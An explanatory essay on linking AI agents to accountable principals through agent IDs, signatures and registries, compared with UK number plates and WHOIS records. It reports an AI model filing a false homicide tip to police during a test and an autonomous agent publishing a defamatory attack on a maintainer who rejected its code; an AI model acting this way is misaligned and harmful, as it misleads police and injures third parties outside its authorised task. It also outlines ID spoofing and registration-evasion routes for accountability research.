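# Tying AI agents to responsible people through technical standards

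## What it means to tie an agent to a responsible person

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions on someone's behalf, such as sending messages, filling in forms, writing code or buying goods. Its principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that ought to answer for what it does. Its operator is the party that runs its software. Principal and operator are often the same, but a company may also run agents for its customers. The law does not treat an agent as a person, so nobody can sue or fine it, and anyone it harms has to find a human or company behind it. This is often hard, because the website, shop or correspondent the agent contacts receives only a message or request.

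Researchers and companies have proposed technical standards that would attach the missing information. Number plates, ownership records for domain names, registration of phone numbers, signatures on software and sender checks on email are older ways of tying a thing to someone who answers for it, and they have had mixed results. Interest in doing the same for agents is now fairly broad. Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 listed traceable identity as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

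### Two incidents of 2026

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic was running a test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. The instructions barred it from buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but Anthropic said they "did not rule out form submissions".

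Anthropic came across the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The statement also called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The harm was small because the tip landed in spam and no homicide investigator received it. Officials did not explain why it went to spam. On 9 October, the company described the case publicly in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions, some of them on websites of US federal, state and local agencies.

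Anthropic traced the tip from its own logs to the Philadelphia police. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic notified them, and only then found it in the site's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If Anthropic had not checked its logs, or had kept quiet, the police would still have had one anonymous message in a spam folder.

The other incident involved matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Volunteers maintain it, and it is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the proposal answered a request labelled "Good first issue", which marks a task set aside for beginners. Scott Shambaugh, one of the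 maintainers, closed the proposal because matplotlib accepts new code only with a human in the loop who can show that they understand the changes. The agent behind the account, called MJ Rathbun, then wrote and published a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh's character.

Shambaugh described the agent as "of unknown ownership" in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a post on his blog, the Shamblog. In a second post, written while the agent was still active and no one had claimed it, he complained of "zero traceability to find out who is behind the machine". About a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side.

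The operator came forward in mid-February, but anonymously. He called the affair a "social experiment" and said that he had neither started the attack nor read it before it went out. Shambaugh believes him. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, using OpenClaw, a program that lets people run agents on their own computers. The operator rotated between models from different providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. He left it running for six days after the attack appeared. He later deleted the virtual machine and the rented server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), which presumably destroyed much of the evidence an investigator would have wanted.

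### From action to agent, and from agent to principal

Holding someone answerable for what an agent did requires two links. The first connects the action to the agent, by showing that a message, for example, came from a particular piece of running software. The second connects the agent to its principal, the person or company it was working for.

In Philadelphia, the link from agent to principal was clear because Anthropic had made the model, run the test and kept the logs. But the police had no link from the action to the agent. They had a tip that purported to come from a possible witness, and they needed Anthropic's logs to connect the tip with a test run.

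The matplotlib case was nearly the reverse. Everyone could see that the code proposal and the attack came from MJ Rathbun, which had an account and a blog under that name, but nothing connected the account to a person. Even the link from action to agent rested partly on inference, since an account name shows only that somebody has the password, and a human could have typed the post. Shambaugh's third post in his series on the Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout*, plots 59 hours of the account's activity, which continued at regular intervals day and night, with the attack appearing eight hours in. No human works like that, and he took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. The pattern doesn't show whether the operator had told the agent beforehand to retaliate against people who got in its way.

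Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, has worked with different co-authors on both links. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent IDs for the link from action to agent. Each ID refers to an "instance", one running copy of an AI system with one user and one history of interaction, roughly a single chat session. The model's name is not specific enough, because two instances of the same model can behave quite differently if their users instruct them differently or an attacker hijacks one of them. The name is also easy to fake, since any program can send the text "Claude" along with a request. An ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string that refers to the instance, and a set of attributes. The attributes can be any information that could matter to someone dealing with the instance, such as past incidents, test results, the company that runs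 it, or the instance that created it.

That last attribute matters when agents enlist other agents. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who asks one instance to run a personalised influence campaign, and the instance creates many others, each working on one target. The link from agent to principal is then a delegation chain, a sequence of permissions that starts with a person and passes from agent to agent. If each instance's ID points to its ancestor, an investigator can follow the chain back.

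An agent can have such an ID while its principal stays unknown. The 2024 paper treats the user's identity as an optional attribute, perhaps appropriate only when the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system deals with critical infrastructure. Identity binding is the process that supplies a principal. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define it as authenticating an identity and linking it to an agent, an instance of the agent, or the agent's actions. They compare it to the way license plates and registries link cars to drivers. Under this definition, an identity can sometimes be linked to an action without being linked to the agent. One of their examples is an internet phone call tagged with the identity of whoever controls the agent that is speaking.

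The same paper proposes three uses for binding. It would discourage abuse that depends on anonymity, such as creating many fake identities to swing an online vote. It would reassure strangers, as checks on drivers reassure people who use ride-hailing apps. It would also help courts apply existing law, for instance with evidence that an agent entered a contract for a given principal. In the paper's account, several parties may share the responsibility, such as the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its work, their employer, or an insurer.

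### Four things that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "agent identity" often treat four separate tasks as one: identifying an agent, authorising it, binding it to a person, and disclosing who that person is.

Identifying an agent means telling it apart from every other agent, and MJ Rathbun was easy enough to identify. Authorising an agent means deciding what it may do, which requires consent from both the people running it and those it deals with. Rathbun's operator had told it to find software projects and propose changes to them, but matplotlib's rules did not let an agent do so alone. Anthropic's instructions left its model free to submit forms, but the Philadelphia police had never agreed to take part in a test. Authorisation does not require names. A cinema ticket admits whoever holds it, and many digital tokens that let one program use another work the same way.

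Binding an agent to a person establishes who answers for it, but who can learn that person's name is a separate matter of disclosure. Much of the unease about binding is about disclosure. Chan and colleagues stress in the 2025 paper that linking an identity to an agent does not mean publishing it. The identity might be visible only to authorised parties, for example when legal action requires it, or the link might reveal only that some real person is responsible. How far a scheme can hide the name while keeping the person answerable is a separate technical question.

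Shambaugh's appeal for the operator to come forward illustrates these distinctions. As proof, he asked the claimant to send him a unique key in a message and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. The claimant could stay anonymous. This is a sensible test of control over the agent, and it would have screened out hoaxers, but it is not identity binding because nobody would have checked who the claimant was.

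### Signatures, certificates and registries

Digital signatures do the same job as Shambaugh's test, with mathematics in place of a shared account. The signer's software creates a pair of matching numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. Signing feeds the private key and a message into a calculation that yields a short string, the signature. Checking feeds the public key, the message and the signature into another calculation that returns yes or no:

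signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = yes or no

The check fails if anyone alters a single character of the message, and nobody without the private key can in practice produce a signature that passes. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a certain key signed exactly this message. It does not show when the message reached the recipient, and a thief can copy an old message and its signature and send both again. Designers guard against this by having the sender also sign the date, the intended recipient and a number that works only once.

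A signature also doesn't show who holds the key. That requires a certificate, which is a statement signed by an issuer that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as a company or a web address. When a browser opens a secure website, it checks the site's certificate against a list of issuers it already trusts. A certificate is one kind of credential, which is a signed statement that its holder can show to others. The website, bank or agent that checks a credential is called the relying party.

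A registry, by contrast, is a list of who holds which identifier, kept by some authority. A relying party has to look the identifier up or ask the keeper to do so. The keeper can open the list to everyone or only to the police, and can correct an entry at any time. An issued certificate, however, still looks valid until it expires, so certificate schemes need revocation, a way to cancel a credential so that later checks fail. A common way to do this is to publish a list of cancelled certificates.

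A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the signed statement is true. An attestation, a signed claim by one party about another, is only as reliable as the signer's checks. When the agent MJ Rathbun commented on GitHub about the responsibility of operators, it named its own operator as "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", that is, itself, and a valid signature would not have made that unchecked claim any more reliable.

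### Three threats to an ID

Chan and colleagues (2024) list four conditions that must hold before a bank can rely on an ID that an agent presents. The ID must arrive unaltered, its claimed author must be the real one, it must belong to the instance that presents it, and the bank must trust the author. An attacker can target the first three conditions.

In tampering, the attacker changes the ID on its way to the bank, perhaps by removing a record of past incidents. The encryption that already protects most internet traffic prevents this. In ID spoofing, the attacker writes a new ID and passes it off as the work of a reputable author. The author's digital signature protects against this if a trusted third party confirms whose key it is. In instance spoofing, the attacker takes a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent. The signature is valid and the author is honest, so the ID must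 also be tied to what this particular instance sends. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching verifiable claims about origin to pictures, text and other content.

Instance spoofing looks like the hardest of the three to stop when people run agents on their own machines. Whoever controls the machine can usually copy the keys on it and give a well-behaved agent's ID to another agent. The 2024 paper explores an implementation mainly for deployers, the companies that run AI systems for their users. Deployers can keep the keys out of users' reach. MJ Rathbun did not fit that arrangement. Only the operator could have vouched for all of the agent's work, since each model provider could at most have vouched for its own share.

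Cryptography cannot provide the remaining condition, trust in the author. That trust depends on how carefully the author checked the facts and on what happens to careless authors.

### Refusal and punishment

None of this would have helped the Philadelphia police unless their form had checked for a credential. As long as most senders don't have one, a recipient can't infer anything from its absence. Most senders therefore need to carry credentials, and there are broadly two ways to get them to do so.

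Anyone may ignore a technical standard, but others will then refuse to deal with them or will do so only on worse terms. This pressure gives a standard its force, whereas a law relies on penalties that the state imposes afterwards on those it can find. HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, spread through such pressure. Chan and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that no central authority enforced it, yet it became the norm because people knew its security benefits and because browser makers, search engines and other organisations pushed for it together. Parties of that size are gatekeepers, whose refusal does enough harm to make a standard compulsory in practice.

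A rule against untraceable agents is hard to enforce because the offender has to be found first. A service can avoid this problem by refusing agents without an ID, since it doesn't need to know who is behind an agent to turn it away. But this also excludes honest users. A police tip line that demanded credentials, for example, would probably lose some frightened witnesses. Chan and colleagues suggest that, as a milder first step, services that handle financial transactions could admit agents without IDs but limit how fast they can make requests.

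A gatekeeper can also enforce its rules only in the spaces it controls. Matplotlib's rule about human involvement was a small standard that kept the agent's code out, but the attack appeared on the agent's own blog, where the maintainers had no say. Shambaugh concluded that refusal and law have to work together. He called for policy on AI identification, operator liability and traceable ownership, and for platforms to be required to enforce the rules. He also pointed out that self-regulation by the large AI companies cannot control open-source models running on personal computers.

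Many existing schemes are mixtures of this kind. The law requires banks to verify their customers and punishes banks that fail to, so banks refuse customers who cannot prove who they are. The state then has to watch a limited number of banks instead of every account holder.

MJ Rathbun's operator had no such scheme to evade. Where schemes do exist, owners have escaped them by six main routes, and how much each route matters varies a good deal from case to case:

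- Not taking part: the owner never registers, or deals only with parties that do not ask for a credential.
- False records: the owner registers under an invented or outdated name or address.
- Straw holders: a real person or company lets its genuine identity stand for something that someone else controls.
- Hiding behind an intermediary: the record names a reseller, agency or service company, and the trail stops there unless that party opens its files.
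- Stolen or copied credentials: someone uses a credential that the issuer properly gave to another.
- Lax issuers: the body that gives out credentials skips its checks, through carelessness or because it earns a fee on each one.

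## Vehicle registration and number plates

Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to number plates. The comparison is worth examining in detail because vehicle registration is a large system that governments have measured for years. The United Kingdom had 42.3 million licensed vehicles at the end of 2025, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle licensing statistics 2025* (2026). Police use registration to identify the people behind millions of offences a year, and drivers have found many ways to evade it.

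### The parts and what each one proves

The manufacturer marks each car with a vehicle identification number (VIN), a serial number that identifies the car and stays with it when it is sold or given away. The plate shows a different number, the registration number, which a person or camera can read at a distance. On its own, a plate proves only that somebody attached that number to the car.

The registry connects both numbers to a person. In Britain the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) keeps it and issues a certificate, called the V5C or logbook, that names the registered keeper. The keeper is responsible for the car's use but need not own it, as the motoring site Honest John explains in *What is a V5C or logbook?*. The keeper must tell the DVLA about changes to the colour, engine, fuel type or chassis, according to the government guide *Change vehicle details on a V5C registration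 certificate (log book)*. An officer who stops a car can compare those details with the vehicle and notice, for example, that a grey hatchback has a plate copied from a blue van.

Most checks involve no officer. The police network for automatic number plate recognition makes about 90 million reads a day with more than 18,000 cameras, according to the RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk*, a summary of an inquiry by MPs. Computers compare these reads with official records. The cameras do not check the VIN, so they identify a car correctly only if the plate belongs to it.

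Some enforcement works without cameras. According to the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, the DVLA and the Motor Insurers' Bureau compare the registry with a database of insurance policies and write to keepers whose cars appear uninsured. Most people comply with the basic duties. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* (2023) put the share of untaxed vehicles in traffic at 1.3%.

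### From photograph to fine

Suppose a camera photographs a car doing 37 mph in a 30 mph zone. The police look up the plate and, within 14 days, send the registered keeper a notice of intended prosecution and a second notice asking who was driving. The keeper has 28 days to answer. The driver then typically gets a £100 fine and three penalty points, or is offered a speed awareness course. The driver may also contest the case in court. A driver who gets twelve points within three years can lose their licence, according to the government's guide *Speeding penalties*.

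The form that Devon and Cornwall Police describe in *Notice of Intended Prosecution* has one part for keepers who were driving and another for keepers who were not. According to the PSNI, Northern Ireland's police, any person or company the keeper names receives their own notice. Police can therefore send notices first to a leasing company, then to its customer, and then to the customer's employee, much as an investigator would follow a delegation chain.

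Police in England and Wales, excluding London's Metropolitan Police, recorded 2,536,194 speeding offences in 2024, and cameras detected 98% of them, according to the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026). Of all motoring offences in the same figures, 51% ended in a retraining course, 37% in a fixed penalty and 12% in court action.

These totals exclude 490,272 cases that the police cancelled, about one in seven of the cases they opened. They cancel a case when they cannot identify the driver, but also when the car belongs to an emergency service or the case misses the six-month deadline for reaching court. The RAC Foundation's *Enforcement* reports a similar cancellation rate for speeding in 2021 and notes that nobody records the reasons, so the cancelled cases can't show how often identification fails. A car whose plate the camera could not read may never become a case.

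### The duty to name the driver

Police can trace a number plate to the vehicle's keeper, but penalty points go to the driver. *Road Traffic Act 1988, Section 172* (1988) therefore requires the keeper to give the police whatever information they demand about who was driving. Anyone else must give any information in their power that may help identify the driver. Failing to do so is itself an offence.

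A keeper has a defence if they did not know who was driving and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. The defence is narrower for a company, which must also show that it kept no record of its drivers and that keeping none was reasonable. Directors and managers are liable alongside the company if they consented to the offence or caused it by neglect. It is therefore risky for a firm not to log who drives its cars, although the section does not require a log. Lincolnshire Police says the company secretary has to answer when a company car is caught speeding.

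The rule that keepers must name the driver works only if the penalty for not answering is at least as severe as the penalty for admitting the offence. In January 2026, magistrates in Bath convicted the licensed keeper of a private hire vehicle who had named someone else as the driver. The penalty was £837 in fines and costs and six points, twice the minimum for speeding, TaxiPoint reported. Prosecutions for failing to identify the driver rose from 88,700 in 2024 to 105,900 in 2025, according to the RAC Foundation. The AA's *Drivers in court 2024*, which counts a wider range of offences, gives 132,871 prosecutions and 82,810 convictions for 2024. On either count, keepers answer in the great majority of camera cases.

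An agent's operator would correspond to a vehicle's keeper, and the user whose instructions led to the agent's action would correspond to the driver. A law modelled on Section 172 would give the operator a fixed time to name that user after an official request. A company that runs agents for customers could not plead ignorance unless it had a good reason for keeping no logs. The duty on "any other person" might matter even more. In the matplotlib case, it would have required each model provider, and the company that rented out the server, to hand over whatever they knew about MJ Rathbun's operator.

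The parallel is weaker on liability, because identifying an agent's operator may not settle who is responsible for what the agent did. Identifying a speeding driver nearly does, since speeding is an offence whether or not the driver meant to speed. Rathbun's operator denied starting the attack, and an agent can also act on instructions from several users, another agent, or text planted on a web page. A simpler option would be to hold the operator liable regardless of who gave the instruction. British councils already do roughly this with parking tickets, for which the vehicle's keeper is normally liable regardless of who parked the car.

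Changes of keeper also cause trouble. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Micura* (2025), as reported by ICLR, the High Court had to consider whether the duty covered a defendant who became the registered keeper only after the alleged offence. An agent might change users several times an hour, so a register that didn't record past users would be of little use.

### Unreadable and copied plates

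Charging drivers by number plate gives them a reason to tamper with their plates. In 2008, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee linked false and cloned plates to evasion of congestion charges in its *Select Committee on Public Accounts Fifth Report*.

A ghost plate looks ordinary to a person, but many cameras cannot read it. An inquiry by MPs, which the RAC summarised in December 2025, estimated that as many as one in 15 vehicles may have a modified, non-compliant plate, though some non-compliant plates are still readable. Transport for London, which has cameras that can detect ghost plates, found non-compliant plates on 41% of licensed taxis in 1,000 vehicle checks and on 38% in a later round of about 800. The RAC's summary presents the fall as a sign that enforcement helped, but a three-point difference between samples of this size could easily be chance.

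A cloned plate copies the number of a legitimate vehicle, whose keeper then gets the fines. People contacted the DVLA 10,461 times in 2024 about fines or letters they had received for a vehicle they did not recognise, up from 7,377 in 2020, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Vehicle Number Plates* (2025). The minister cautioned that these are not confirmed cases of cloning, since some come from mistyped registration numbers. The count also presumably omits some victims who resolve the matter with whoever sent the fine and never contact the DVLA.

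The weakness lies mostly with the businesses that make the plates. UK law requires plate suppliers to register with the DVLA, check that a customer is entitled to the number, and keep records. The Observer's *DVLA urged to curb 'licence plate Wild West'* (2026) reported more than 45,000 approved outlets and six enforcement officers. The DVLA struck off two suppliers in 2025. One had made cloned plates for a gang later convicted of murder, and police found three different sets in and around the stolen car the killers abandoned. The newspaper's reporters bought a plate registered to someone else without showing documents.

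The DVLA's records may have been accurate in all these cases, but a plate has no signature, so a careless supplier can make one that matches somebody else's entry. Digital signatures would deal with this kind of forgery, although thieves can copy digital credentials too.

Countermeasures are recent. A proposed standard would require flat plates and make ghost plates harder to obtain, and officials are considering tighter checks on suppliers, according to the UK Parliament's *Vehicle Number Plates* (2026). In September 2026 the government funded a national centre that will coordinate roads policing and is testing goggles that can spot doctored plates. A driver who avoids daily charges with an altered plate could soon save more than the maximum fine for displaying a plate incorrectly, which is £1,000 according to the Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government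 funded roads policing team*.

### Paper tags and shell companies

In Texas, the problem was how temporary plates were issued. Car dealers could log in to a state system and print paper tags for vehicles they had sold. Some licensed dealers entered false details and produced authentic tags, according to the Lamb County Leader-News' *New Texas license plate law takes effect*. A 2021 FBI investigation found that three people had sold more than half a million fraudulent tags to buyers across the country, CultureMap Fort Worth reported. The buyers wanted to avoid paying for insurance and registration. Some drivers also used fake tags to avoid tolls, according to CBS News' *Texas law to replace temporary paper license plates with metal ones*.

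These tags were worse than ordinary forgeries because the state's own system had produced them. An officer who looked one up might well have found a matching entry full of invented details.

The campaign for a new law began after a police officer died in 2022 while chasing a car with fraudulent plates. Since 1 July 2025, dealers have had to issue metal plates at the time of sale, and four new limited-use plates have replaced six kinds of temporary tag, according to *House Bill 718*, a guide from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). A dishonest dealer could print unlimited paper tags, but metal plates come from a stock that the state distributes and tracks, which limits how many one dealer can misuse before somebody notices. The law also makes fakes easier to spot, because most kinds of paper tag are now suspicious on sight. Paper tags issued before the change stayed valid until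 they expired, according to TxDMV's guidance for police, *Texas License Plate Changes* (2025).

It is less clear how far fraud has fallen. TxDMV's *DMV HB 718 Operations and Procedures* (2025) gives a total of 193 under the results of the department's dealer compliance work between 15 July and 24 October 2025, and announces a shift to reviewing dealers by risk from January 2026. That total measures the department's own activity, not how many cars still carry fraudulent tags.

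Other American owners form a company in a state with low vehicle taxes and light requirements, Montana being the best-known example, and register the car to the company. The plate is genuine, the VIN matches and the registry entry is true, but it names a company that may do nothing except hold the car. Finding the person then depends on what information the state has about the company's owners. A shell company could hold the registration for an AI agent just as easily.

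### What the scheme needs from cars

Cars are physical, expensive and relatively few, they use public roads, and they can be seized. Their small number probably matters least for registration, since domain name registries manage longer lists. Turnover matters more, because a car can have the same keeper for years, while an instance of an agent may last for one conversation. If a registry needed a new entry for each instance, most of the work of maintaining it would go into agents that had already stopped.

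Police across the UK can seize an uninsured vehicle without first establishing who owns it. They seized 158,785 in 2025 and have seized 2.8 million since they gained the power in 2005, according to the RAC Foundation. To get the vehicle back, the owner has to come forward and pay £192 for removal and £26 a day for storage. The police may dispose of it after 14 days. Even so, the Motor Insurers' Bureau estimates that 335,000 uninsured vehicles are on the roads on an average day.

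This works because losing a car is expensive. The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun deleted its machine himself and seems to have lost little. A court or hosting company can shut down a rented server, but the owner may have a copy of the agent running elsewhere within minutes. Requiring a deposit from operators would restore some of this deterrent, but it would also keep out hobbyists.

Cloned plates are also easier to detect because a car can only be in one place. If the same plate is read in two distant towns at the same moment, one of them is a clone. An agent can run in thousands of copies at once, so simultaneous uses of the same ID would not be evidence of cloning unless each instance had its own ID.

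It is even harder to find an equivalent of public roads for AI agents. Nearly every useful car journey uses roads where the state can install cameras without the driver's permission. Agents, however, work through privately run websites, and each site decides whether to run any checks. A few very large platforms could serve a similar role to public roads for shopping or payments, but they would not cover everything an agent does online.

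The comparison with plates also leaves out a second registry, of drivers. The DVLA held 53.6 million driving licence records in May 2026, and about 6% carried penalty points. Points stay on a driver's record even after the driver sells the car. People who use agents have no equivalent licence, and someone barred by one operator can usually open an account with another.

### Proposals to register agents

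Vahtras (2026), in *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, considers what a registration framework for agents could look like. Chan and colleagues want it to be possible, though not necessarily required, to associate an agent's actions with a legal identity. They don't propose a compulsory public register, but some of their suggestions resemble parts of a vehicle registry. In their example of a company run by agents, each agent has at least one human who can answer for it, and either the people dealing with the agent or a third-party mediator can learn who that is. They also suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold identity information, partly for privacy. Information attached directly to an agent's output is vulnerable much as a number plate is, since others can strip out metadata and may be able to remove watermarks.

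A register of agents could follow the vehicle model, with an entry for each agent, or the company model, with an entry for each organisation that runs agents. The company model works better for short-lived instances. The operator would register once, give every instance an ID linked to the operator's entry, and keep its own records of who used which instance. Dealer plates, which a car dealer can move from one vehicle to another, are a loose precedent. But the arrangement relies on operators keeping honest logs, and an anonymous hobbyist with a home computer has little reason to register.

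A register also needs rules on who may search it. The DVLA does not publish keepers' names, but it sells them for £2.50 a record to car park companies that belong to an accredited trade association. These companies bought 14.4 million records in 2024/25, up from 1.57 million in 2011/12, according to the RAC Foundation. Websites could make far more requests about agents than car park companies make about cars. If any site with a complaint could buy the name of the person behind an agent that cheaply, a closed register would give users little privacy.

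## Domain name ownership records (WHOIS)

For years, anyone who registered a .com address had to supply a name and postal address, which the public could look up. This duty came from private contracts rather than a statute, which makes it the closest precedent for a standard that would require owners of AI agents to identify themselves, for instance as a condition of using a large platform.

### The chain of contracts

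A registrant is the person or organisation that holds a domain name. Registrants buy names from a registrar, a retailer such as Tucows or IONOS. Each ending, such as .com or .org, has a registry, which keeps the master list of names with that ending. Browsers and email programs depend on this list to find the right computer, so a name stops working if the registry removes it. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, accredits registrars and sets the contracts for generic endings such as .com. Those contracts don't cover country endings such as Denmark's .dk.

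ICANN's contracts required registrars to collect contact details from their customers and publish them in WHOIS, a directory that anyone could search for free. Registrars had to require customers to give accurate details, and could cancel a domain name if its holder gave wrong details and did not promptly correct them. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported in 2005 that the US Department of Commerce and ICANN had amended their memorandum of understanding to require ICANN to improve the accuracy of WHOIS data.

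Cancelling a name is a little like seizing an uninsured car, except that a new domain name costs very little.

### How accurate the records were

GAO found that the registrant's name or address was missing or obviously false in nearly 5% of .com, .org and .net records. As a test, it reported some of the errors to ICANN, and 33 of them were not corrected.

A plausible record can also be false, which takes more work to discover. The *Study of the Accuracy of WHOIS Registrant Contact Information* (2010), which ICANN commissioned from NORC at the University of Chicago, sampled 1,419 records from 16 countries to represent 101 million domain names. Researchers checked whether post could reach each address and searched phone books and other independent listings for a link between the registrant's name and the address. They then telephoned registrants, using numbers they had found themselves, to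 ask whether they had registered the domain and whether the details were right.

Only 22.8% of the records fully passed all three tests, and 7.8% failed all three. The first figure rises to 46.5% if we allow small errors and count registrants whom the researchers traced in some other way.

The strict figure makes the records look worse than they were, because an honest registrant could fail by having an unlisted number or declining the survey. Carelessness explained much of the remaining failure. Some people entered "self" as the registrant's name, and one registrant gave the address of the owner of the computer she was using. More than a fifth of those interviewed had never heard of WHOIS. All 529 registrants NORC spoke to by phone acknowledged their domain names, so it found no stolen identities. NORC suggested that there was little need to steal an identity, because a registrant could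 enter any name or none.

Even an accurate record could name the wrong person. ICANN's definition treated a name as correct if it belonged to whoever had made the agreement with the registrar, even if they made it for someone else's benefit. The address could be a post office box, so a stand-in who collected the mail would have met the standard.

### Why registrars did not check

The contracts did not require proof of identity or address. Only registrars were well placed to check, because they dealt with the customer and took the payment. But checks cost money, and domain names are cheap. A registrar that asked for a passport would also have lost customers to one that didn't. NORC concluded that everyone involved would have to cooperate to remove this commercial disadvantage, and that registrants would pay for the checks through higher fees.

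One cheap option was to compare the registrant's name and address with those on the credit card, since banks have usually checked their cardholders. NORC thought this would help somewhat, although criminals can buy stolen card details. Checking all the records centrally was nearly impossible because registrars filled in the fields differently and the researchers had to sort out many of them by hand.

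British number plate suppliers have a similar incentive to skip checks, but the law requires them to check, whereas registrars mostly had to respond to complaints about existing records.

ICANN later sampled the records itself and planned to test them at three levels: syntax (does the email address contain an @ sign?), operability (does the phone ring?) and identity (is the registrant the person named?). It published operability results every six months from December 2015 to June 2018. The identity tests never began, and ICANN's *WHOIS Accuracy Reporting System (ARS) Project Information* (2023) still lists them as "TBD".

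ICANN's *WHOIS Accuracy Reporting System (ARS) Phase 2 Cycle 6 Report* (2018) covers the last round, which sampled 12,000 records from about 185 million domain names. At least one email address or phone number worked in 98% of the records, but all the email addresses and phone numbers worked in only 55.5%, ranging from 33% to 79% by region. The overall share of records where everything worked had been 70% two years earlier, and failing phone numbers caused most of the drop.

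The 98% and NORC's 23% measure different things. The 98% comes from an operability test, which shows that a message would arrive somewhere. A criminal with a free email account can pass it. The result is useful for sending a warning but much less useful for finding a defendant.

ICANN's follow-up to the January 2017 sample led to 4,681 complaint files. ICANN closed 2,669 of them without contacting the registrar, about half because the record had changed since the sampling. Of the 2,012 sent to a registrar, 69.5% ended with the domain name suspended and 16.3% with changed or updated data. The contracts could be enforced, but they were much better at shutting names down than at finding out who held them, and a suspended registrant could buy another name.

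### Privacy services and the people who used them

Registrars and other companies also sold services that kept some or all of a customer's details out of the directory. A privacy service publishes the registrant's name but replaces the other contact details with its own. A proxy service is itself the registrant and lets the customer use the domain name, so the customer's name does not appear. About 15% of the records in NORC's sample listed a privacy or proxy service.

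Many people suspected that criminals were the main customers of privacy and proxy services. Clayton and Mansfield tested this for ICANN in *A Study of Whois Privacy and Proxy Service Abuse*, using more than 70,000 domain names. They collected names from lists of phishing sites, fraudulent banks, unlicensed pharmacies and other harmful sites, and compared them with the names of roughly similar lawful sites. A contractor then telephoned a sample of the registrants who had published a plausible number.

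Clayton and Mansfield counted a registrant as unreachable if a privacy or proxy service hid the details, if the record had no usable phone number, or if the person who answered denied registering the name. An unanswered call alone did not count.

| Group of domain names | Used a privacy or proxy service | Registrant unreachable by phone |
|---|---|---|
| Legal pharmacies | 8.8% | 24.2% |
| Law firms | 13.4% | 33.6% |
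| Banks | 28.2% | 44.6% |
| Lawful adult websites | 44.2% | 55.1% |
| Misspellings of popular addresses | 48.2% | 67.7% |
| Advance-fee fraud | 46.5% | 88.9% |
| Unlicensed pharmacies | 54.8% | 91.8% |
| Names registered for phishing | 31.2% | 92.5% |

Use of a privacy service is a poor sign of crime. Lawful adult sites used privacy services more than phishers did, and banks used them nearly as much as phishers, possibly because whoever set up a bank's domain name didn't want a call at night when online banking failed. The criminal groups stood out because about nine in ten of their registrants were unreachable, whether they paid for privacy or gave false details.

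The lawful groups are not representative of lawful websites in general, and some of the telephone samples were small, but the gap is wide enough that neither problem is likely to explain it.

Clayton and Mansfield concluded that banning privacy services would affect a substantial amount of lawful activity, while criminals would probably switch to false details. Some registrants use both methods. CircleID's *Proxy Privacy User Higher for Illicit Domains* (2011) describes more than 100 illicit pharmacy domains that lost their privacy service after complaints, which exposed false ownership records. A privacy service can reveal only the details it holds, and the same limit applies to schemes that would hold an agent owner's identity in escrow.

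In one week's phishing reports from 2012, 2,121 of the domain names belonged to legitimate websites that attackers had broken into, and only 449 to people who had registered them for phishing. Even perfectly accurate ownership records would usually have led investigators to another victim. Similarly, a hijacked AI agent's ID would point to an honest owner.

False records could still help investigators. It is hard to invent hundreds of identities without repeating details, so investigators could group domain names by the fake details they shared. Some criminals had also used their real names early in their careers, and investigators could sometimes trace a later fake record back to an early genuine one. People who registered misspellings of brand names faced civil claims rather than prosecution, but they also had reason to hide such links. A brand owner who could see that one person held hundreds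 of these names might be able to deal with all of them in a single legal action.

### The end of public records

Public records also exposed people who had done nothing wrong. Anyone, including spammers, could copy the addresses and phone numbers in WHOIS. The DNS Research Federation's *Privacy/Proxy Services* lists harassment, stalking and identity theft among the dangers registrants were trying to avoid. A person who ran a political blog from home had to publish their home address, rent a post box, pay for a privacy service or enter false details.

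It is hard to say how common such misuse was. Leontiadis and Christin (2014), in work that began as a project for ICANN, pointed out that it could harm legitimate registrants, while malicious ones often hid behind false data. Their draft report for ICANN estimated that misuse would affect 44% of registrants, but Clayton and Mansfield considered the figure rather speculative because so few people had answered the surveys.

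Investigators had come to depend on the WHOIS directory. According to *Trends in the Transposition Journey of Art 28 of NIS2* (Moynihan, 2024), police used it to investigate online crime, intelligence agencies searched it for patterns, and companies used it to pursue trademark infringers. They could search it within seconds, without asking anyone's permission.

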